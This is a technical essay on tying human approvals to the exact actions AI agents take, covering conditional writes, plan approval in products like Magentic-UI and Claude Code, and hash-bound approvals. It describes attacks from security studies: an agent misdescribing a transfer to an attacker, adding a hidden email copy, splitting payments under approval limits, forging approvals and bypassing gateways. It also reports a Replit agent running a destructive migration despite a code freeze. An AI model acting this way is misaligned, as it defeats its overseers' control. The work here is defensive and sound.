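The general method, compare-and-swap, changes a value only if it still equals the one last seen, and otherwise reports a failure. The system that holds the value compares and writes in a single step, so no other process can change the value in between. Terraform uses a similar comparison to reject outdated plans, and code hosts can refuse a merge if the latest commit is not the one someone reviewed.

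A web server can send a record with an entity tag, a label that identifies the record's current version. When the client later asks to change the record, it returns the tag in a header called If-Match. If the record now has a different tag, the server refuses the request with the status code 412, "Precondition Failed". Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, say this is meant to prevent a "lost update", in which one client overwrites another's work. After a successful update, the server can return the new tag, as Fielding (2022) explains in *HTTP Semantics*, the current standard (RFC 9110).

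Suppose an agent proposes cancelling order 5120. At 10:00 the harness fetches the order, which contains two lamps for $80 and is at version 17, and saves the tag. A manager reads the order and approves the cancellation. At 10:20 a colleague adds a desk that the customer has just asked for, which makes it version 18. At 11:00 the harness sends:

```
PATCH /orders/5120
If-Match: "17"

{"status": "cancelled"}
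```

17 doesn't match 18, so the server returns 412 and the order stays open. The harness shows the manager the added desk and asks again whether to cancel. If she still wants to, the harness sends a new request with "18".

A database can make the same comparison with a version column:

```
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'cancelled', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 5120 AND version = 17;
```

At 11:00 no row has both that id and that version, so the database reports zero rows changed. The harness must treat this as a refusal. Kubernetes gives each object a resourceVersion for the same purpose.

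The harness has to save the version when it fetches the record the manager will read. If it fetched the latest tag just before sending the request, the tag would match and the desk would go unnoticed. The model shouldn't supply the version either. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the bank-transfer tests) compared versions written by the model with versions recorded by the software, using 3,456 proposals from three models. The check allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of cases when it used the model's version, and in none when it used the software's. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different version from the one in its input in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes that version happened to match the changed record.

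http.dev's *If-Match* advises clients whose request is refused to fetch the record again, reapply the change and resubmit it with the new tag. That works for someone editing a document, but here an automatic retry would apply the manager's approval of version 17 to version 18. Zheng and colleagues tested agents in a setting where no retry was safe. Agents that learned only that the version had changed, and then read a possibly outdated copy, retried after 48.2% of refusals. When the refusal named the failed condition and gave the current value, agents retried after 1.6%. Clear refusal messages therefore reduce pointless requests, but the harness still has to block retries.

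### Checking and writing separately

A harness could instead read the order at 11:00, confirm it is still at version 17, and then send an ordinary cancellation. Zheng and colleagues tested this approach on a PostgreSQL database with 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. When they altered the database exactly between the check and the write, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe change, the same share as with no check. When they altered it at random times, at most 0.2% did. The database's own conditional writes allowed no unsafe changes in 3,520 trials.

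As with hashing a file again before a run, the remaining gap matters mainly if someone can time a change to fall within it. The same problem arises when a separate system checks permission. If that system confirms the manager's authority and someone withdraws it before the write, the order database cannot detect the withdrawal unless the write itself includes the check.

### Strict and loose conditions

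A version number changes with every edit, including edits that don't matter. If the colleague had only added the note "customer called", the order would still have moved to version 18 and the server would have refused the cancellation. Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of condition:

| What the condition compares | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Omitted hazards that got through, of 5 |
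|---|---|---|
| A counter for the whole database | 100% | 2 |
| The record's version number | 80% | 2 |
| The facts that make the action safe | 0% | 5 |

The 80% depends on the mix of changes in the test, because the version check blocked the action after every harmless change to the record itself and allowed it after harmless changes elsewhere. The last column covers hazards that the researchers deliberately left off the list of facts, such as an expired approval. The version check caught three of these because they changed the record. A condition on facts can miss hazards that nobody thought to list, but a version check still catches those that change the record.

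Strict conditions become impractical on busy records. When 16 programs were editing the database, mostly harmlessly, and each action followed a wait of only 0.3 seconds, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition on facts, 33.5% with the version check and 3.5% with the database-wide counter. A person may take an hour to answer, so approvals would lapse even more often and, as with Cursor's strict comparison, people might stop reading the prompts.

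For the cancellation, the condition should include the facts on the manager's screen that could change her answer: the customer, the items, the total and whether the order has shipped. The harness can leave out internal notes. If people rarely edit the record, or nobody can undo the action, checking the version number is safer and worth an occasional repeat request for approval.

Entity tags don't always fit this kind of choice. If-Match needs a "strong" tag, which changes whenever the bytes of the response change. Nottingham, an editor of the HTTP standard, quotes a developer who wanted to use a database version as the tag but ran into this rule, because the server can format the same version in different ways. Jurkovikj's draft *Semantic Validators for HTTP* proposes a separate tag for the meaning of a record, with the server deciding which differences count.

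The facts may also be in different records. If the warehouse keeps its own table of shipments, sending the parcel doesn't change the order's version, so the condition has to cover both tables. Even then, one statement may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues tested a command that should delete a file only if another table has no references to it. The command kept the file when a reference already existed. When another program was adding a reference at the same moment, the database deleted the file in all 100 trials, because the command could miss a reference that the other program hadn't finished saving. The researchers fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record before checking or changing anything. The typical deletion then took 2.31 milliseconds instead of 2.10.

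### A value that changes and changes back

Suppose a colleague puts the order on hold at 10:20 because of suspected fraud and removes the hold at 10:40. At 11:00 the facts of the order are the same as they were at 10:00, so a condition that tests those facts passes, but a version check fails because the version number has gone from 17 to 19. Programmers call this the ABA problem, because the value goes from A to B and back to A.

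Whether the approval should still hold depends on what the manager relied on. If she cared only that the order hadn't shipped, checking its current state is enough. If the fraud check found something that would change her decision, she needs to see it. Bhadane and colleagues' system for insurance claims takes the stricter approach and doesn't restore an approval when the old value returns.

An entity tag that the server computes from the record's contents also misses the hold, because identical contents produce an identical tag. A version counter avoids this unless someone restores an old copy of the database, which also returns the counter to its old value. A later edit can then produce a second version 18 with different contents. Adding a new random identifier to each version prevents the two from matching. The browser monitor doesn't have this problem because it records each change as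 it happens instead of comparing the state at two moments.

### Services without conditional requests

Many services don't support If-Match. RFC 9110 says that a server "MUST" evaluate the condition, but Thomson (2025), in a message to the HTTP working group, explains that the requirement applies only to servers that choose to support If-Match, and that most resources don't. A server without support may ignore the header, cancel the order and report success. The harness then can't tell from the response that the server never checked the version.

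Under Infusionsoft's design rules for its own services, a server should return an error when it receives a conditional header it doesn't support. A server can also require a condition by returning 428, "Precondition Required", when a request lacks one, as errorlookup's *428 vs 412* explains. A developer who isn't sure how a service behaves can try to update a test record using an outdated tag and see whether the server refuses the change.

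Some services that don't support conditional requests still let a client lock a record. The harness can lock the order at 11:00, compare it with what the manager saw, cancel it if it matches, and release the lock. Locking it at 10:00 would keep it at version 17 while she decides, but would also stop the colleague from adding the desk. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking before an agent reads if wasted model calls would be worse than missed collaboration. That makes sense for a step that takes seconds. A lock held while a person decides should at least expire, because otherwise one unanswered request could block the order all day.

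If the service offers neither, the harness can reread the order and immediately send the cancellation. Putting both operations in one tool call shortens the gap but doesn't close it unless the service performs them in a single step. Rereading the order first may be good enough if a colleague can reverse the cancellation. If cancelling also sends an immediate refund, it may be better for the manager to open the order and cancel it herself.

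## Approving a plan whose later steps depend on earlier results

The checks so far compare an action with the one a person approved, so the action has to exist when she approves it. When she approves a plan, most of the actions may not exist yet. A bookkeeper asks an agent to chase unpaid invoices, for example, and at 10:00 the agent proposes five steps:

1. Find invoices more than 30 days overdue.
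2. Pick a recipient for each one.
3. Draft the messages.
4. Send them.
5. Mark the invoices as chased.

Only the search is ready to run, so the harness can write it out as a tool call with fixed arguments and compute a digest of that call. The other four steps have no arguments yet, because the recipients depend on what the search finds and the messages depend on the recipients. The harness could store a digest of the plan's text, but that digest would be the same whether the agent later emailed 12 customers or 400. Terraform's plans have a milder form of this problem, since some values remain unknown until Terraform applies the plan.

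The results of one step can also go out of date before the next. If the search runs at 10:05 and a customer pays at 10:20, the agent may still send that customer a reminder at 10:30.

### A benchmark for gaps between steps

In *Mind the Gap* (August 2025), Lilienthal and Hong studied such gaps using AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in which an agent uses banking, travel, office and workplace chat tools. They removed tasks about malicious instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. In 56 of these, the reference solution reads something and later acts as though it hasn't changed. The researchers tried three defences, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model.

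One defence rewrites the user's request before the agent plans. "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. This cut the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest the drop was small because the tasks were too explicit to leave much room for different plans. Rewording also can't help much if the agent has no tool that checks and acts in one call.

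Another defence monitors the agent's tool calls. GPT-4o listed pairs of calls that could leave a gap, based on the tool descriptions, and a program stopped the agent when it was about to complete such a pair. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The monitor had access to the agent's tool calls but not to the user's request, which the researchers had considered when they labelled the tasks by hand.

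The remaining defence fuses two tool calls into one, so the model doesn't run between them. In the chat tasks, this cut the average interval from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. However, a fused call doesn't necessarily check anything. In one logged run, the agent read a colleague's blog and wrote a post that drew on it, and the software then replaced the posting call with a tool that fetches a page and posts. The text was already written, so fetching the page again would help only if the tool compared it with the version the agent had read.

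With all three defences, the share of executed runs with a gap fell from 12% to 8%. Both figures are far below the 55 of 66 plans that the researchers had labelled by hand, and the researchers don't explain the difference. They may have counted only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 56 tasks is about 8, and 8 of 66 is 12%. If so, both figures leave out most of the gaps.

The benchmark measures how often a change between steps could matter, but doesn't measure how often such a change causes harm. The tests involved no human approval, and GPT-4o is now an old model. There has been little direct follow-up. Rashidi found only one other paper in this category, the browser study by Jiang and colleagues, which deals with changes during a single step.

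Work on conditional writes suggests that better models alone won't solve the problem. When Zheng and colleagues let agents write without a final check, Gemma4-31B made unsafe changes in 41.7% of decisions, the same rate as the much smaller Qwen3-4B. That rate reflects how many hazards the researchers built into the test. Neither model could detect that the data had changed, and their stated confidence predicted unsafe decisions no better than chance.

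For the invoices, a useful fused tool would take an invoice number, check whether the customer still owes the money, and send the reminder only if they do. The tool would detect a payment made at 10:20, but a payment could still arrive between the check and the email.

### What accepting a plan authorises

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and edits files. The prototype first writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the plan and must accept it before any step runs.

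Accepting a plan in Magentic-UI doesn't authorise every action. The developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and runs those that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, without asking. For a button click, which might be either, a language model decides whether to ask. The user must also approve any website outside an allowed list. If the coordinating agent decides the plan needs to change, it shows the user a new one.

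The plan still leaves the agents a lot of freedom. Mozannar and colleagues found that agents often did more during a step than its description implied, and an agent that encounters an error can change its approach without going back to the coordinator. Three of the 12 participants in their user study were disappointed that the system hadn't adopted their changes to the plan. The researchers chose plain language for the plans because users would find a program harder to understand, but their format can't express branches.

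They also tested 24 attacks, none of which succeeded with the default protections. With those protections turned off, malicious text on a web page could get the agent to log into Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions.

In Claude Code, accepting a plan sets how closely the user supervises the rest of the session. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the user can approve the plan and then review each edit, or approve it and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions. If the user started the session with permission checks turned off, they can see almost no further prompts after accepting the plan. A user can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally switches between modes, approves the plan if the approval prompt is open.

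In auto mode, the reviewing model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request. By default, it also blocks messages containing sensitive details unless the user has authorised those details for that recipient. It might therefore stop the invoice reminders, since the bookkeeper's request named no recipients. A user can add a limit in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the reviewing model will enforce it. But Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a permission rule for any limit that must hold.

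Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an approval with clearer boundaries. The plan names the websites Claude may use and the approach it will take. Claude needs further permission for any other site and for sensitive actions such as downloading a file, and it may not make purchases at all. According to the guide, Claude won't depart from the plan without asking. Software can easily check a web address against the approved list, but deciding whether a click fits the approved approach takes judgement.

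xAI's *Plan Mode* covers a coding agent that starts building when the user approves the plan. If the user had previously chosen to approve everything automatically, that setting takes effect again at this point. Before approval, the agent's editing tools can change only the plan, but shell commands can still write to other files.

Cursor's *Plan Mode* lets the user revise a plan and then click to build it. *Plan mode*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, complains that this click also switches the session to the ordinary agent mode. Cursor can save the plan in the project's workspace to share it with a team, and a colleague might edit it there after the user has read it. Comparing digests of the plan's text would reveal that edit.

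### The invoice plan, approved in different ways

Say the search finds 12 invoices, each for a different customer, and one customer has no billing contact. If the agent skips that customer, the job takes 35 tool calls: one search, 12 contact lookups, 11 emails and 11 updates to mark invoices as chased.

| What the bookkeeper approves | Approvals | What she sees before the emails go out |
|---|---|---|
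| Every tool call | 35 | Each email, one at a time |
| Each step, once its details are known | 5 | All 11 emails together |
| Limits, at the start | 1 | No emails |
| A fixed sequence with a message template, at the start | 1 | The template, but no recipients |
| The plan, then any change to it | 2 | Only the case with no billing contact |

**Approving each step.** Once the agent has drafted the messages, the harness can list every address and the full text of each message in an action manifest and compute a digest, as it would for any other action. The earlier steps only read records and write drafts, so they may not need approval. The bookkeeper could also approve the emails and the updates together, on condition that the harness marks an invoice only after its email has gone out. One approval at 10:15 would then cover everything the job changes, and she would know far more about those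 changes than she did at 10:00.

At 10:00 she could approve limits: up to 15 emails before noon, only to billing contacts already on file, about invoices worth no more than $20,000 in total. The harness has to keep the running totals where the agent can't change them, and any sub-agents' actions must count toward the same totals. If it checked each email separately, it wouldn't detect that a sixteenth exceeded the limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines this problem of individually acceptable actions adding up to something unacceptable. One of the four approval screens in its user study links a new request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

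Limits restrict how much can go wrong, but they don't ensure that any particular email is correct. A reminder with the wrong amount, or one to a customer who is disputing the bill, would still be within every limit.

The harness could fix the sequence of steps by turning the plan into a short program that takes each invoice, finds the billing contact, fills in a template, sends the message and marks the invoice. The agent then can't add an attachment or an extra step. Jiang and colleagues mention a related design, CaMeL, which separates planning from execution and checks later tool calls against explicit policies.

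This method can still go wrong if the data is wrong. If someone enters the wrong due dates and the search returns 400 invoices, the program will email 400 customers, so it also needs a limit on the number of emails. The template has to be fixed too, because a model that writes each message freely could promise a discount. If a customer has no billing contact, the program would skip that invoice and report it.

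**Asking again when the plan changes.** When the agent finds no billing contact, it might suggest writing to the customer's sales contact instead. The bookkeeper approves that address, and all 12 reminders go out after two approvals. If ten customers had no billing contact, she could face 11 approvals, unless the harness combined the exceptions into one question. She could also tell the agent at 10:00 to skip such customers, and then only one approval would be needed.

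This method works only if the system detects the change. Magentic-UI relies on a language model for that, which might treat the sales contact as a minor detail of picking recipients. A rule that stops any email to an address outside the billing list doesn't depend on the model's interpretation.

### Interruptions and broad authority

Approving actions one at a time is slow, but an early check can prevent mistakes from spreading to later steps. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study with 48 participants, confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Users in earlier research for the same study were dissatisfied with confirming only at the end. For the invoices, checking the recipients before the agent drafts anything could keep it from writing to the wrong people.

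People disagree about how many checks are worthwhile. In Magentic-UI's study, six of the 12 participants thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval, while two wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of every action as "already showing strain". It reports growing support for choosing the kind of oversight based on a task's length and stakes.

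Broad rules set in advance may not protect people better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance. One group was asked to approve each action, another saw only the actions a model referred to them, and a third set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private data.

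The group with rules answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. The group asked to approve everything blocked 60%, and the group with model review blocked 54%. Setting the rules also took time, so the total time saved compared with asking for approval of everything was small and uncertain.

Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Part of this difference may arise because people who had chosen "never" didn't get the prompts. That can't explain the whole result, since the group with rules blocked less even after counting automatic refusals. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison wasn't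 fully random.

A limit in a plan raises the same difficulty, although the study didn't involve plans. If the bookkeeper's rule is "ask before emailing a customer", she'll get 11 prompts after all. Those prompts wouldn't guarantee careful decisions, because the group asked to approve every action still let through 40% of the excessive ones.

Even 35 approvals would take less than five minutes at roughly eight seconds per decision, the average in that group. Having to stay at her desk while the agent works is a greater burden on the bookkeeper. If she can return at 10:15, approving the finished batch gives her the most information for one interruption. If she can't, limits let the agent finish without her. She could cap the first run at three customers, read what the agent sent, and raise the cap for the rest.

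## Binding an approval to a hash of the exact action: Agent Step-Up and Microsoft's toolkit

A harness can bind an approval to an action once every detail of that action exists. For the migration, every detail exists by 10:00, when the agent proposes `python migrate.py --env staging`. Before asking the developer, the harness writes the details into an action manifest and computes a digest of it. It then stores both with her approval.

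### What the manifest contains

A manifest for the migration could look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | Change that it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `run_program` | Another tool receives the same arguments |
| Arguments, with types | A list of texts: `migrate.py`, `--env`, `staging` | Someone adds or alters an option |
| Program path | `/usr/bin/python3` | The name python leads to another program |
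| Working directory | `/srv/shop` | The command runs another folder's migrate.py |
| Resolved target | Database `shop` on `db-staging.example` | "Staging" now stands for another address |
| Requester | Agent 7, working for the developer | Another agent uses the approval |
| Session | 31 | A later session uses the approval |
| Input files | Digests of migrate.py and config.py | Someone edits either file |
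| Expected state | Migration 41 was the last to run | Someone has already run this migration |
| Expiry | 12:00 | The run starts too late |

The command supplies only the program's name and arguments, and the harness must look up the rest. It records types because the text "true" and the logical value true look the same on a screen but can make a tool behave differently. Agent Step-Up, built by Kodathala and colleagues, gives each tool a fixed list of typed arguments and refuses any call with an unknown argument. It also allows only one amount per call. Otherwise a compromised agent could add a second amount of −10,000 to a payment of 10,000, and a check that added them up would get zero.

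At 11:00 the harness looks up the program path, the target and the file digests again, builds a new manifest, and compares its digest with the stored one. The expected state and the expiry are conditions, so the harness must also check that they still hold. A matching digest shows that nobody has altered the condition "migration 41 was the last to run", but the harness has to query the database to find out whether it is true. It also has to compare the current time with the expiry.

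Manifests often end up in logs, so they shouldn't contain passwords or account numbers in plain text. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) allows a salted hash instead, which is a hash of the value combined with some random text. The system that carries out the action must be able to compute the same hash from the real value.

### One way to write each action

Most tool calls use JSON, a text format for structured data that lets a program write the same call in many ways. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, define a canonical form:

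- no spaces or line breaks between elements;
- field names in a fixed order, at every level;
- lists in their original order;
- one spelling for each number, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002;
- one spelling for each text, and one encoding (UTF-8) for the result.

SHA-256 then turns the canonical text, however long, into 256 bits, which software usually prints as 64 characters. For a manifest M, the digest is

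h = SHA-256(JCS(M)).

Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, and a brute-force search for a pair would take about 2^128 attempts.

Suppose an agent writes the migration call in one order and later sends it again in another. A third call names a different folder:

```
A: {"tool": "run_script", "args": {"path": "/srv/shop/migrate.py", "env": "staging"}}
B: {"args": {"env": "staging", "path": "/srv/shop/migrate.py"}, "tool": "run_script"}
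C: {"tool": "run_script", "args": {"path": "/srv/shop-old/migrate.py", "env": "staging"}}
```

| Call | Canonical form | Digest (placeholder) |
|---|---|---|
| A | `{"args":{"env":"staging","path":"/srv/shop/migrate.py"},"tool":"run_script"}` | DIGEST-1 |
| B | `{"args":{"env":"staging","path":"/srv/shop/migrate.py"},"tool":"run_script"}` | DIGEST-1 |
| C | `{"args":{"env":"staging","path":"/srv/shop-old/migrate.py"},"tool":"run_script"}` | DIGEST-2 |

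A and B have the same canonical form, so they have the same digest. C differs by four characters, and its real digest would look nothing like theirs.

RFC 8785 covers only how JSON is written. If a fourth call gave the path as `migrate.py`, its digest would differ from A's even if both paths led to the same file, so the harness has to resolve names before hashing. Agent Step-Up makes paths absolute and, where it can, follows symbolic links. It also converts email addresses to lower case and keeps shell commands as lists of arguments rather than single strings.

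Resolving too little causes needless refusals, but resolving too much is dangerous because two different actions can have the same digest. Agent Step-Up reduces a web address to its scheme, host, port and path. Taken literally, this drops the query string, the part after the question mark, which often determines what a request does. Numbers can cause the same problem. RFC 8785 treats them as double-precision values, which can't represent every whole number above 2^53, so the account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would have the same canonical form. The RFC recommends writing such numbers as text.

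*JCS Canonicalisation Discipline for Agentic-Payment Receipts* (Hopley, 2026) lists other choices to settle before software computes a digest. "12:00 UTC" and "13:00 in a zone one hour ahead" are the same moment but different texts, so Hopley requires times to be written as whole milliseconds since 1970. If the order of a list doesn't matter, the format still has to specify an order. Software should reject a value of the wrong type instead of converting it, since two programs may convert it differently.

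Schrock's format also follows RFC 8785 but writes times as text, which Hopley forbids. The same payment would therefore have different digests in the two formats, and Schrock warns against assuming that digests from different protocols match. Both documents are individual drafts from companies that promote their own receipt formats, so neither is an agreed standard.

### From tool call to signed approval

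Agent Step-Up puts a gateway, a program on a separate machine, between the agent and the tools that can do damage. A call that needs approval goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway the call, with an optional explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway normalises the call into a manifest, computes the digest h, and checks its policy, which can allow the call, deny it or require approval.
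3. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores the manifest and gives the agent an identifier for the request, and nothing else.
4. The user opens an approval page on their phone. The gateway builds the page from the manifest and sends it straight to the phone, so the agent can't alter it.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a challenge that contains h. It uses a passkey, a private key that stays on the user's device and that they unlock with, for example, a fingerprint.
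6. The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key and marks the request as approved.
7. The agent returns with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used, in a single operation, and runs the stored call.

If the agent resends the arguments in the last step and their digest differs from h, the gateway returns the error `effect_mismatch` and runs nothing.

The challenge is itself a digest:

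c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest}))

The tag identifies the format, and the nonce is a random value that makes every challenge different. The last field is empty unless the user has also ticked "allow similar", which creates a standing grant with its own digest. The field names keep the values separate. If the gateway joined the values without them, identifier 12 with nonce 345 would give the same text as identifier 123 with nonce 45, and one signature would fit both.

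Other designs work similarly. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the approver's device signs the hash of a single action. Kite's *Passkey security overhaul* (2026) describes a released product whose passkey challenge covers the type of action, its target and a hash of the parameters.

### Comparing digests or running the stored call

A harness can make sure that the approved call is the one that runs by letting the agent resubmit the call and comparing digests, or by ignoring anything the agent submits and running a stored copy. Agent Step-Up compares digests if the agent resubmits the arguments, but it always runs the stored copy.

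Running the stored copy is simpler because there is no second version to check. If the harness compares digests instead, it runs the agent's version, so every route to the tool needs the check and the digest has to cover every detail that matters. If a harness compared shortened web addresses and then used the agent's full address, the agent could add any query string. A harness that runs the stored call would at worst send the request without its query.

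It's easy to forget the digest check on one of the approval routes. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026), a decision record in the documentation of an open-source content management system, describes agent software that compared a digest of the reviewed step on one screen. A second screen, the Tool Playground, had no digest to compare, so an approval there wasn't tied to what the person had reviewed.

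A comparison is still necessary when a different system carries out the action. Agent Step-Up can issue a short-lived signed token that contains h, and the receiving system checks the token against the call. Schrock considers this check stronger than one by software in between, because the receiving system can refuse a request that bypassed the approval service.

### The proofs and their assumptions

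Kodathala and colleagues checked Agent Step-Up with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove statements about a security protocol or find counterexamples to them. In their model the agent is completely hostile. It chooses every call, sees every signature and can send the gateway anything.

Tamarin gave the expected answer for all 53 statements. This doesn't amount to 53 proofs that Agent Step-Up is safe, because the statements also cover weaker designs, and for some of them the expected answer was an attack. For Agent Step-Up, the main results are that an action runs only if the user approved that exact action, and that each approval runs at most one action. The result about exact approval depends on three assumptions:

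- The user decides from the details that the gateway shows, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the device can register a user's first passkey.
- The approval page shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign.

The researchers removed each assumption in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time. Without the first assumption, the agent can explain a transfer as "send 5 to alice" while the call pays 500 to an attacker, and a user who reads only the explanation signs for the 500. The signature is valid and matches the actual call, but the user didn't mean to approve that call. The assumption about the page is needed because a phone signs a challenge without displaying it.

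### Attacks with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 trials in which a scripted agent tried one attack at a time against Agent Step-Up and several weaker designs. The approvers were simple programs, not people, and each had assumed habits, such as approving without reading 30% of the time.

Binding each approval to the exact action, as Agent Step-Up does, stopped all the tested attacks that happen after approval. When the user instead approved a whole run or session, the agent always succeeded in replacing the arguments, using an approval twice, extending a standing grant to a new recipient, or switching a symbolic link. One-time codes also failed against replaced arguments and switched links, because a code isn't tied to a particular action. The researchers had expected these results, which show that the software works as designed. A real attacker could still combine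 techniques or invent others.

What the user sees matters more for attacks before approval. The researchers replayed recorded calls from AgentDojo in 609 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attack. The agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to do what the user had asked. When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. When it saw the details from the gateway and compared them with the task, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval.

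That approver compared everything perfectly, which no person would. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever the page included one, and the rate for that approver stayed at 54% despite the gateway's details. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%, so an interface for busy people should probably leave the explanation out.

Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 language models as approvers, since some coding agents already let a model decide. In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, but refused it when they saw the actual recipients. Across 23 attacks, the share that the models refused rose from 30% to 98%.

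The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the full details, compared with none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test emails contained placeholder text instead of a real message, and the models objected to it. Without those objections, the rate would have been about 2%.

### The phone and the flood of requests

Using a second device made no measurable difference. Confirming on the phone led to the same outcome as confirming with the same details on the agent's own machine in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The other three differed because only the phone version offered "allow similar". That option helped a fairly careful approver, but for a careless one it raised the success rate of attacks that stretched a grant from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

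The result was almost certain in advance because no test attacked the display of the agent's machine. Approving on a phone is worthwhile if that machine may be compromised, since malicious code there could change what the user sees or click "approve". The experiments neither support nor contradict this argument.

Limiting requests helped only partly. Without limits, an agent that kept asking always got an attack approved eventually. With one open request at a time and a lockout after three refusals, it still succeeded in 45 to 60% of trials. These rates come from the simulated approver's assumed error rates, so they don't predict how people would behave.

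### Microsoft's decision record 0030

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that enforces rules on agents while they run. Microsoft (2026) presents it as a companion to its Agent Framework, which developers use to build agents. The toolkit's decision record 0030, accepted on June 11, 2026, specifies approvals that each apply to one action and fail closed, so any doubt leads to a refusal.

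Kodathala and colleagues ran their attacks on the toolkit and called it the strongest outside design they tested. Its digest covers the whole action, so when they replaced the arguments after approval, the toolkit rejected the action with the error `action_digest_mismatch`. Adding a recipient under an unexpected field name also changed the digest. Each approval works only once, and a language model's output can serve as advice but can't count as a person's approval.

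The toolkit departs from RFC 8785 by writing decimal numbers in Python's format, which the project documents. Python writes the decimal number one as 1.0 and a hundred-thousandth as 1e-05, while RFC 8785 requires 1 and 0.00001. Three of the five sample values the researchers tried would have a different digest in a program that follows RFC 8785 in another language.

The second program then finds a mismatch and the action is refused, even though nobody has changed it. This is a compatibility problem and doesn't let an unapproved action run. As with strict sandboxes, though, a team might turn the check off after too many false alarms. Teams can avoid the mismatch by writing amounts as text or by using a library that follows RFC 8785. Hopley reports that such libraries in eight programming languages produced identical output in all 192 comparisons.

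The toolkit leaves some protection to the surrounding application. It accepted 50 open requests, and the application must decide how to show an action and where the person approves it. Unlike Agent Step-Up, record 0030 doesn't require the approver to sign the digest.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

An agent can compute the digest of its own call. If it can also write to the approval database, it can store that digest and mark it "approved" itself, so the entry doesn't show that a person agreed. A signature prevents this only if the agent can't use the signing key. Wang's prototype had a weakness here because it kept its key in a file the agent's account could read.

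With a shared secret, anyone who can check an approval can also create one. With a passkey, the gateway holds only the public key, so it can check approvals but not create them. When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the passkey with a shared secret in their model, each approval still applied to one exact action and worked once, but an outsider could no longer tell whether the user or the gateway had produced it. Schrock also requires the ability to check approvals to be separate from the ability to create them, so that the company running the approval service can't forge one, and forbids whoever proposes an action from approving it.

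*Agent Authenticator* gives the agent its own key, which is held in secure hardware and identifies the agent to other services. The person approves with a separate passkey. An agent that registered the first passkey in its user's name could approve its own calls, so Agent Step-Up requires a one-time token for registration, sent to the user through a separate channel.

The agent must also have no other way to reach the target. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, requires every action to pass through its checks. UT Austin's slides describe a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive migration on a live database, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The same credentials worked for the development and live databases, and nobody saw the exact migration before it ran. An agent with such credentials can skip the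 gateway and its signatures. With Agent Step-Up, the gateway holds the credentials and the agent gets only a session token.

Settings that disable the checks need the same care. Kite gives operators a switch for each of its approval checks in case they have to undo an update. An agent that could change those switches could bypass the checks without a key.

### Where a matching digest doesn't help

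A digest covers only what the manifest lists. Agent Step-Up's manifest records the tool, arguments, targets, requester, session and times, but no digests of input files. If its gateway ran `python migrate.py`, someone could edit the script after approval without invalidating the stored call or the signature. A team that uses it to run scripts would have to add the file digests or a snapshot.

A digest doesn't limit what the action does either, as the commit that included the developer's notes showed. It also treats each action separately. In one test, an agent split a $500 payment into ten payments of $50, each too small to need approval. This always worked until the researchers limited the total over a period of time, which prevented it every time.

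A digest also can't make a person understand the action. Schrock states that a valid receipt doesn't establish comprehension, legality or safety. The draft has an optional record of what the approval page contained, but that doesn't prove that the text reached the screen or that anyone read it. For example, a user may approve a web address that has a look-alike Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, and the digest of that address will still be valid.

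Agent Step-Up's page is meant to make such details visible. It lists every recipient in the title, marks invisible characters, and warns when a command contains code typed directly into it. For the migration, the page should begin with the database the script will change, and the 64-character digest can go at the bottom.

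## Payment approvals: expiry, single use and protection against replay

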